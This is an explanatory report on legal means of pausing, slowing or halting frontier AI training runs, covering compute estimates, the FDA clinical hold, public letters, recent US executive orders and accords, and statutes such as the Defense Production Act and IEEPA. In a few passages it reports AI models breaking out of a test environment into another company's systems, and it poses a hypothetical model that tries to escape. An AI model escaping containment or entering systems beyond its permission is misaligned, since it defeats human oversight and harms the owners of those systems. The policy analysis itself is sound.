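# Binding rules to pause or slow frontier AI training: what US and international law lack, and what is proposed

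## Training runs, compute and what it takes to stop them by law

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Developers make one in a training run, a very large computation that sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Most proposals to pause or slow frontier AI concern these runs. Some would forbid runs above a certain size, some would make developers wait for permission, and some would let a public official stop a run under way. As of early December 2026, no treaty caps the size of a training run, and no US statute was written to halt one.

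### From pretraining to release

Work on a frontier model starts with pretraining, usually the longest stage. The developer splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. In post-training, the developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Staff also begin using the model internally, for instance to write code for its successor. This internal deployment can start well before release or happen without one.

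The stages overlap, since developers often keep training models that are already on sale. Partly for that reason, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to a model from the start of the large pretraining run onward as part of a single model's lifecycle.

A law could intervene at any of these points. Before pretraining begins, the developer has to reserve chips and plan the run, so it knows roughly how much computation the run will take, and the Commission expects it to make that estimate before starting. An official could require notice or refuse permission at this stage. Once the run has begun, a law has to interrupt it, and someone outside the company has to know that it is happening. Post-training is harder to catch, because it can consist of many smaller runs and a rule about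 "new models" may not cover it.

Release is the easiest point to police because the public can see the product, but by then the model already exists and may have been in use inside the company for some time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta...*, reported that one was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A rule that covered only releases would not have applied to the prototype.

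### How much computation a run takes

Laws that single out frontier models often do so by compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run (the usual abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that most people still use. To process one token, the model uses each of its parameters (roughly, its weights) in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and this costs about twice as much, or 4 operations. The sum is 6 per parameter per token:

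compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 operations

That is four and a half times the 10^25 operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model has "high-impact capabilities", and a little under half the 10^26 threshold that several American instruments use.

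The formula leaves out some of the computation, chiefly a part that grows with the length of text the model considers at once. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) contains a fuller count for three of Meta's Llama 2 models, with totals 12, 13 and 20 percent above the formula's. The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgement, within 30 percent, so the error matters only for a run close to a legal threshold. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. For those models, "parameters" in the formula means the active parameters, which is how *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) defines the term. Entering the full number can cause a larger error, making the estimate several times too high.

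Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than ordinary training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts one forward pass for the model to generate an answer, another for a reference model to evaluate it, and then an ordinary training step. The arithmetic above gives 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 operations per parameter for each token of the answer.

A rule must also define which computation counts toward the total. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety tests and failed experiments. If it distills a large model into a smaller one, by training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs, it may also leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A fixed threshold becomes a worse way to identify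 frontier models as chips and training methods improve.

Someone who knows neither the parameters nor the tokens can estimate compute from the hardware instead: the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times the useful operations each performs per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations a second. Training never gets all of that, and 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the peak, is a reasonable working figure. For 100,000 such chips:

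100,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

On the same chips, the run of 4.5 × 10^25 operations would finish in 13 days. An official relying on quarterly reports could easily learn of either run only after it had finished.

The largest actual runs seem to take longer. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. If this outsider's estimate is right and the chips performed like those in the example, the run took between 4 and 6 × 10^26 operations. Faster chips would raise the total. Fithian argued that a developer could hardly hide a job of that size by pretending to use the chips for something else. A run that long would also give officials months to act.

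### Pause, slowdown, ban, licence and reporting duty

People use the word "pause" for rules that work quite differently. The differences are plainest when officials, having made the rule, do nothing further.

| Rule | What it requires | If officials do nothing further |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | The developer tells an authority about a run or a model | Training goes on |
| Licence | The developer obtains permission before it trains | Training does not start |
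| Slowdown | Developers keep within a limit on how fast models advance | Training goes on within the limit |
| Pause | Developers stop a defined kind of training for a time | Training resumes when the term ends |
| Ban | Developers stop a defined kind of training, with no end date | Training stays stopped |

The AI Act contains a reporting duty of this kind. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations. The notice can come due before training ends, but the developer may keep training in the meantime. A slowdown, which its advocates tend to call pacing, might cap how much the largest training run may grow each year.

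These rules are harder to tell apart when they depend on conditions. A pause can end when developers meet a safety standard rather than on a set date, and it can also begin when a condition is met. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model. It cites a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A pause is effectively a ban if nobody can meet the condition for restarting, and so is a licensing requirement if officials never grant a licence.

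### The clinical hold, a halt power in drug law

A halt power is legal authority for an official to order that training stop, with a penalty behind the order. Five questions bring out how close any given rule comes to one:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What triggers it?
3. Does it reach training, or only release?
4. Who can order a stop?
5. What happens to those who disobey?

American drug law has an answer to each, with clinical trials in place of training. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The rule binds this company, called the "sponsor". The agency can put its trials on clinical hold, which FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend an ongoing one. This power covers the research stage, long before the drug goes on sale.

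For a first-phase trial, the grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to the subjects, unqualified investigators, and too little information to assess the risks. In later phases, the agency can also act if the plan is clearly deficient in design. It can act before anyone is harmed if there is too little evidence to assess the risks, and the sponsor must supply what is missing.

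The director of the FDA division that reviews the application normally issues the order and does not have to wait for the head of the agency. Under the regulation, as reproduced in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal rules), the director can give the order by telephone and must send the sponsor a written explanation within 30 days. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the agency first tries to resolve the matter through discussion. When the agency places a hold on an ongoing study, no new subjects may start on the drug, and patients already in the study are expected to come off it unless the agency lets them continue for their own safety.

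The hold ends only when the agency tells the sponsor that the trial may proceed. After dealing with the problem, the sponsor submits a complete response. The statute requires the agency to reply within 30 days, according to an FDA rule notice, but the sponsor must keep waiting if the agency misses that deadline. A sponsor that disagrees with the reasons for the hold can ask for reconsideration.

The FDA can terminate the IND of a sponsor that breaks the rules. The sponsor must then end every trial under the IND and recall or otherwise dispose of the unused drug. Normally the FDA first proposes termination in writing, gives the sponsor 30 days to reply and offers a hearing. If a trial presents an immediate and substantial danger to health, the director of the FDA's drug or biologics centre must terminate the IND at once, and the hearing comes afterwards.

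When an agency issues a hold on a drug trial, it already has the sponsor's safety data and trial plan to review. This may be the hardest part of the system to copy for AI training. An official who could stop a training run but had no such file would have to take the developer's word or act without evidence. Drug reviewers also have long-established tests for toxicity, while there is no agreed standard yet for judging how dangerous a half-trained model is.

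### Three public letters

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March of that year, and the letter has gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, though they did not say how to verify it, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that the pause was not meant to cover all AI research or any products already on the market.

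The laboratories did not observe the pause, and no government imposed the moratorium. A columnist in Deseret News (2026) wrote that none of the calls before 2026 had made any difference, which seems right for training runs. The signatories had also asked for public oversight of highly capable systems. The European Union has since legislated for some oversight, but it was already working on its AI Act when the letter came out.

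On 22 October 2025 the same institute published a statement that went further. Its signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The full text also requires strong public support. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, the institute's Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

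Signatories of the superintelligence statement disagreed over whether it called for a ban. One wrote in Asia Times that it called for a global ban, not a temporary pause as in 2023, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety wrote about it in its newsletter, and the Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015. It is thin as a draft law because it has no test for recognising a superintelligence project in advance and does not specify who would decide when its two conditions hold.

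The letter "Pacing the Frontier", of 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatories at launch, all employees of leading AI companies (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). The number passed 1,200 within a day. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints the letter and passes on a rough count that put the signatories at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

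The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research done largely by AI. They did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording played down the danger, which he considers far greater. Mowshowitz replied that the restraint allowed people to sign who agreed on little beyond the need to prepare.

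OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast after the Hugging Face breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that do not, which is why the signatories went to the government.

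In September, the lead legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI wrote to the companies that coordinated initiatives to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms" capable of preventing a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). They could only request this, because none of the three laws was written to let an official halt a training run. As of November, the US and Chinese governments had both refused to slow AI through regulation, Nautilus reported.

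## Federal executive orders, from mandatory reporting to a voluntary accord

From October 2023 to January 2025, US government policy was to require developers to report their largest training runs. President Joe Biden set this policy by executive order, an instruction from a president to the departments under him. A president can sign an executive order without a vote in Congress, but he can only use powers that the Constitution or an existing statute already gives him, and his successor can cancel the order just as quickly. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office. For frontier models, the orders and agreements Trump has signed since rely on developers to cooperate, with no penalty for those that decline.

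### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly capable model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were models that help non-experts make biological weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control through deception.

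Nobody can tell from the plan for a training run whether the finished model will do any of that. The order therefore set numerical thresholds, to apply until Commerce wrote better ones:

- 10^26 operations for models in general
- 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- for computing clusters, a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre with fast internal networking

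The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a fairly small model trained on genetic sequences could still help someone design a pathogen. It would also have reached much smaller organisations. At the working speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second for an H100 chip, 1,000 chips get there in about three days:

10^23 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds

The cluster threshold equals the theoretical peak computing power of roughly 100,000 H100s. Owners of clusters that large had to report each cluster's location and computing power, even if no one was training a large model on it.

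A developer had to describe its ongoing and planned training, the security around it, who held the model's weights and how they protected them. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The order relied for its legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Wilfully refusing to supply the information is a crime under the act, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

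Commerce ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Companies would have reported every quarter on current work and anything planned for the next six months, so officials could have learned of a large run before it started. Public comment closed in October 2024. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and it did not issue one afterward.

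Even a finished rule would not have given officials the power to halt training. A developer whose model did badly in a safety test had to report the result but could keep training. Commerce could ask follow-up questions, but it could not refuse permission, because the developer did not need any. The order would have given officials something like a drug sponsor's file, but not the power to impose a clinical hold.

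### Executive Order 14409

Trump issued his main order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), concerns the defence of computer systems. One part sets up a clearinghouse through which government and industry find and repair software flaws, and another directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3 covers frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to build a testing process and a framework for working with developers.

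The test for a "covered frontier model" is classified and measures only advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

The test also applies later than Biden's thresholds did. A developer can calculate before a run starts whether it will pass 10^26 operations, but an agency can only test a model that is at least partly trained. However, a capability test can detect a dangerous model that took too little compute to train to reach a compute threshold.

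The framework is voluntary, and developers can use it in three ways. They can ask the government whether a model under development is "covered". They can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. And they can work with officials to choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure. The developer sets the date of the partner release, and public release may come later. The order provides no penalty for developers that decline to take part or release a model early.

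By September the framework existed, but the public could not read it. On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), wrote to Trump asking him to publish it. The signatories ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that parts might have to stay secret, but wanted to see the standards and the procedure. They feared that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. They also thought the framework could be used "to deny or restrict access for the general public".

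The order's text grants no such power, but the worry is plausible. A company that sells to the government may find it hard to refuse a request from the NSA, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a delay was voluntary or the result of official pressure.

### What clause 3(c) prevents

Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The clause applies to their development as well as their publication, release and distribution, so it covers training.

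Suppose the NSA tests a half-trained model and finds that it can break into the control systems of a power grid. Section 3 lets the agency designate the model as covered, share its assessment and ask for early access. Under 3(c), however, officials cannot read the section as letting them require the developer to get permission before it continues training.

Section 3(c) is only a rule for reading section 3. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, omits the words "in this section", which makes the clause sound like a general promise against licensing. Section 5(a) of the order preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws, so if an existing statute lets an official stop a training run, 3(c) does not take that power away.

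An executive order also cannot bind Congress, which could pass a licensing law next year regardless of 3(c)'s statement about section 3. A later president could revoke the order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's. The clause does not mention reporting duties or orders to stop a training run already under way, neither of which is a licence. Officials would need to find authority for both elsewhere, because the omission does not grant it.

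A developer could not sue under section 3(c) alone, because under section 5(c) the order creates no rights enforceable in court. If an agency tried to impose a licence, the developer's better argument would be that no statute permits one, which it could argue without the order. In practice, 3(c) matters mostly inside the government, as a signal to agencies of what this president does not want them to build.

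### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. He published the accord on his social network, Truth Social, as one page of text and one page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

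The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now also called SpaceXAI. Mascellino lists OpenAI's signatory as its president, Greg Brockman, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names its chief executive, Sam Altman.

The accord consists of four layers of controls and audits. In December the companies agreed dates for them with the administration:

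| Layer | What the company undertakes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
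| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all of the above and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord covers more than the early-access framework. Its first layer applies to both training and release, and the accord addresses biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity. But none of its four layers specifies a finding that would require a company to stop. If an auditor reports that a model in training has escaped its test environment, the board committee must ensure that the company deals with the problem, and the company decides whether to pause, patch the software or do something else.

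Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The statement sets no date and commits nobody to support a bill. Even if the accord were faithfully written into law, it would create a duty to monitor and audit but no duty to stop, because the accord's text doesn't include one.

No law currently makes the accord enforceable. Congress did not pass it, no agency issued it as a regulation, and a president's signature does not turn a joint statement into law. The accord also has no penalty for a company that withdraws. Trump called it "morally binding".

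Arnold & Porter point to indirect legal risks. A regulator or private party might sue a signatory for deceptive practices if it claimed to follow the accord and did not. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act against a listed company if breaking its commitments amounted to a material misrepresentation. Courts might treat the four layers as the ordinary standard of care, even for companies that never signed, and customers might write them into contracts.

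These routes would punish a company for misleading people or for carelessness, usually after the event. They don't allow any official to stop a training run because it is dangerous. A signatory that announced it was leaving the accord would probably be harder to accuse of deception than one that stayed in and cheated.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the first deadlines

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The force was to consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent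 as members.

The Force's task is to coordinate the federal government's work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to a Trump post reproduced in RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The Force can bring together officials who hold legal powers, but this gives it no power over developers.

The Justice Department set up a task force in October to work with Clayton's group. It is to coordinate prosecutions and civil cases involving AI, mainly targeting foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudulent companies. *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bracewell, 2026) notes that it will also advise on legislation to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It absorbs an earlier departmental AI task force, and the department's AI lawsuits now go through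 it. A developer that breaks an existing law could therefore face these prosecutors, but training a very capable model breaks no federal law.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force, apparently the same Force, met the six companies and agreed the dates in the table above. The White House statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, is noncommittal in places. For example, a company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January. According to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on the meeting, the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

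Companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start work with no agreed standard to check against. The companies themselves are to write those standards. With the deadlines set, observers can check early in 2027 whether the signatories have done what they promised. The deadlines did not change the accord's legal status, and Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called it "nonbinding".

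### A federal definition of "super intelligence"

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, the order uses the statutory definition of artificial intelligence for the new term. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, which includes film-recommendation engines as well as frontier models. The signatories of the 2025 statement on superintelligence meant something very different by the word.

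The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to send Trump draft legislation with a new federal definition. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the draft had to address whether the definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one for artificial intelligence, and which other statutes would need to change to match. The deadline was 28 November. No draft appears to have been made public by 4 December, and Arnold & Porter note that the order did not say whether one would be.

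On the day of the deadline, Trump instead posted that the SEC chairman would "soon be making that term mandatory". He did not explain for whom or how, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*.

The order places no duty on private companies and sets no penalty. It matters for limits on training only because a binding rule must define what it covers. If Congress adopted a new definition, laws that rely on the current one could cover more or fewer systems. A statute restricting "super intelligence" in the order's present sense would cover nearly all AI software, while one using the 2025 signatories' meaning would cover systems that may not exist yet. A bill can avoid the confusion by including its own definition, but the word's two meanings still make it harder to tell what a politician supports or opposes.

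### The administration's case and its critics' reply

The administration mainly argues that mandatory limits would make the country less safe by slowing American companies. In its fact sheet, the White House accepts that more capable models raise new security concerns, but it wants to get "the best and safest tech" into use quickly so that hospitals, utilities and the military can defend themselves against attackers who will also have AI. In the administration's view, government should act as the industry's partner. On 29 September, the day of the accord, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

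Trump also has economic reasons. He regards AI as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market, the Associated Press reported. He wants to keep states from imposing their own rules and signed an order on this in December 2025. In November he wrote that only "foolish leadership" would say no to the riches AI brings.

The defensive argument has some merit, but it mainly concerns who gets to use a finished model. A model that finds software flaws can help repair them, and a hospital without access to it is worse off if criminals have something similar. The argument applies much less to a more capable model still in training, whose developer may not know whether it can control the model.

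The worry about losing a race applies more directly to training, and an agreement among countries could address it. But according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. With domestic limits also rejected, any slowdown in training would depend mostly on the companies' own restraint.

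Trump says that restraint is enough and has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes his adviser David Sacks, who said after the signing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the accord but called it only "a start". The article also notes that on the day of the ceremony, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, some people at the company saw the danger but could not get their superiors to act. The accord's outside auditor and board committee are a sensible response to such a failure, but they too answer to the company.

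Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argues that technology executives cannot reliably police themselves. She cited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who signed the accord, and fears that advanced chips could reach Beijing. Her example concerns trust in executives more than the safety of training.

Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that as models grow more powerful, it becomes harder to oversee them and to understand why they act as they do. If so, voluntary checks that work today could fail on the next model, and a company would have to notice the failure itself and choose to stop. Stuart Russell compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette, since their own leaders concede a serious chance of disaster.

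In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, which puts the public closer to the critics on speed. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though Trump will still be able to veto what they pass. Some business leaders have also moved toward binding rules. In November, the Leadership Now Project, a business group, published a plan that includes government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That authority would let officials keep such a model off the market, but its developer could continue training it.

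## Existing statutes a US president might use to stop a training run

Neither Trump's orders nor the accord lets an official stop a training run, so a president who wanted to would need a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose. Suppose an American company is training a frontier model at a data centre in Texas, and the president learns that the half-trained model has tried to break out of its test environment. The company refuses to stop the run, and the president wants it halted by tomorrow.

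The Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, surveyed existing US laws in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written while Biden's reporting order was in force. It concluded, in short, that the government could not use them to track and license AI chips or the training and release of frontier models. It considered the laws on defence production, exports, economic emergencies, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection more promising than foreign-investment review, the Atomic Energy Act and an emergency section of the Communications Act.

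A single stop order requires far less administration than a licensing system, so the Texas case might be easier. The president would still need a statute whose wording covers the order.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that factories would make what the military needed for the Korean War. It has since widened the act's definition of "national defense" several times, and under federal guidance the term now includes preparing for terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics. A president could plausibly argue that it also covers a dangerous AI model, but would have trouble finding a power in the act to stop work on one.

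The best-established power is the priority order, which makes a company fill a government contract before its other contracts. Agencies use it routinely, including for software. If the company in Texas rents its chips from a cloud provider, the Pentagon could place a priority order for the same chips and push the training run off them. But the government would have to pay the usual price. For 100,000 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour each, that comes to:

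100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million a day

Renting 100,000 chips for four months would cost the Pentagon about $580 million, and a judge might question why it was renting chips to leave them idle. A company that owns its chips and doesn't rent them out has a simpler defence, because the regulations normally let it reject a priority order for a service it does not perform.

The allocation power is much broader. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes two ways to apply it to AI. Officials could reserve scarce chips for companies that meet licensing requirements, or order companies that do not meet them to put other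 work ahead of dangerous frontier models. The second kind of order comes close to a stop order for the Texas run. The act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, so a government lawyer could argue that training is a service the president may allocate.

The same study calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely use of the act, and says no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, disagrees about the history in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), where he counts the pandemic orders that redirected masks and vaccines to American buyers. But officials then were trying to get scarce goods to people who needed them. The president in the Texas case doesn't want anyone to have the chips, so a court would probably ask what he was allocating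 and to whom.

The government came close to testing these powers on an AI company in February 2026. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted its AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and threatened to invoke the act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

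Rozenshtein thought the strength of the threat depended on what Hegseth was demanding. If he wanted the existing model without the contractual restrictions, the broad allocation power arguably favoured the government. If he wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety training, that looked more like an order for a new product, which the act does not clearly let the government demand. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that if Congress meant to grant such a power, it should have said so plainly.

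An order to stop the Texas run would be harder still to defend, because the government would not be requesting any product. The act also presumes that the government needs what a company makes. Hegseth faced a similar problem when he called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" while treating its technology as essential to defence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) notes that the two sides were still in a legal dispute in September.

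Two other parts of the act would be easier to use, though neither can force a company to stop training. Section 705, the basis for Biden's reporting rule, would let the president subpoena a company's test results within a day. Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved, but it doesn't bind a company that refuses to join. The Institute for Law and AI suggests that developers could use it to agree on a pause, or on a pace for increasing the size of training runs. Trump invoked section 708 in June 2026 to get weapons manufacturers to cooperate, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

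All of this assumes the act stays in force. Its main powers were due to expire at the end of September 2026, and Congress renewed them, but apparently only until 11 December. Trump signed a stopgap funding law with that end date on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The bill text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) contains a section extending the act, and American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* also lists the act among the laws covered. The 2014 and 2019 renewals lasted five and six years, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. On 4 December the president could still use the act against the Texas run, but its main powers would expire a week later unless Congress extended them again.

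Congress may also narrow the act when it next passes a longer renewal. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) published a draft amendment that would limit a president's control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days. Such a limit would affect a chip-rationing scheme more than an order to stop one training run.

### The emergency powers act

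The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis for most American sanctions, has language better suited to a stop order. After declaring a national emergency, the president can "prevent or prohibit" the use of property and transactions involving it, and people who wilfully disobey face up to 20 years in prison. But the emergency must concern a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the president can act only on property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

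The threat in the Texas case is domestic, but the president might argue that it has a foreign source because China could steal the model's weights. To show a foreign interest, he might point to an overseas investor with shares in the company. That argument isn't absurd, because the Treasury reads "interest" broadly when it enforces sanctions. However, if a small foreign shareholding were enough, a president could use the act to shut down almost any large American company, and a court would probably reject that.

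Trump can already draw on one emergency, declared in Executive Order 13873, which concerns foreign adversaries exploiting American information technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a poor fit for restricting an American model because the order was meant to screen imports.

The Berman Amendment also bars a president from using IEEPA to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" such as books, films and news. Two federal judges relied on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The exemption would help the company in Texas less, because no information has to cross the border while a model trains. The company could argue that stopping the run indirectly blocks export of the finished model, but that argument becomes much stronger once there is a model to export.

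The Supreme Court narrowed the act on 20 February 2026 in Learning Resources v. Trump. It held, by six votes to three, that the president's power to "regulate" imports in an emergency does not include imposing tariffs. The ruling does not settle the Texas case, because a stop order is not a tax and "prohibit" describes it far better than "regulate" describes a tariff. But it suggests that the Court will be wary of a president who finds a large new power in old emergency language. For almost 50 years no president had used the act to impose tariffs, and none appears to have used it to stop an American company's research at home.

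### Export controls and the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends items on its control list to certain countries. The list includes advanced chips, which is how the US government limits what Chinese developers can buy. But a company that trains a model on chips already in Texas exports nothing by running them, so the licence requirement does not cover the training run.

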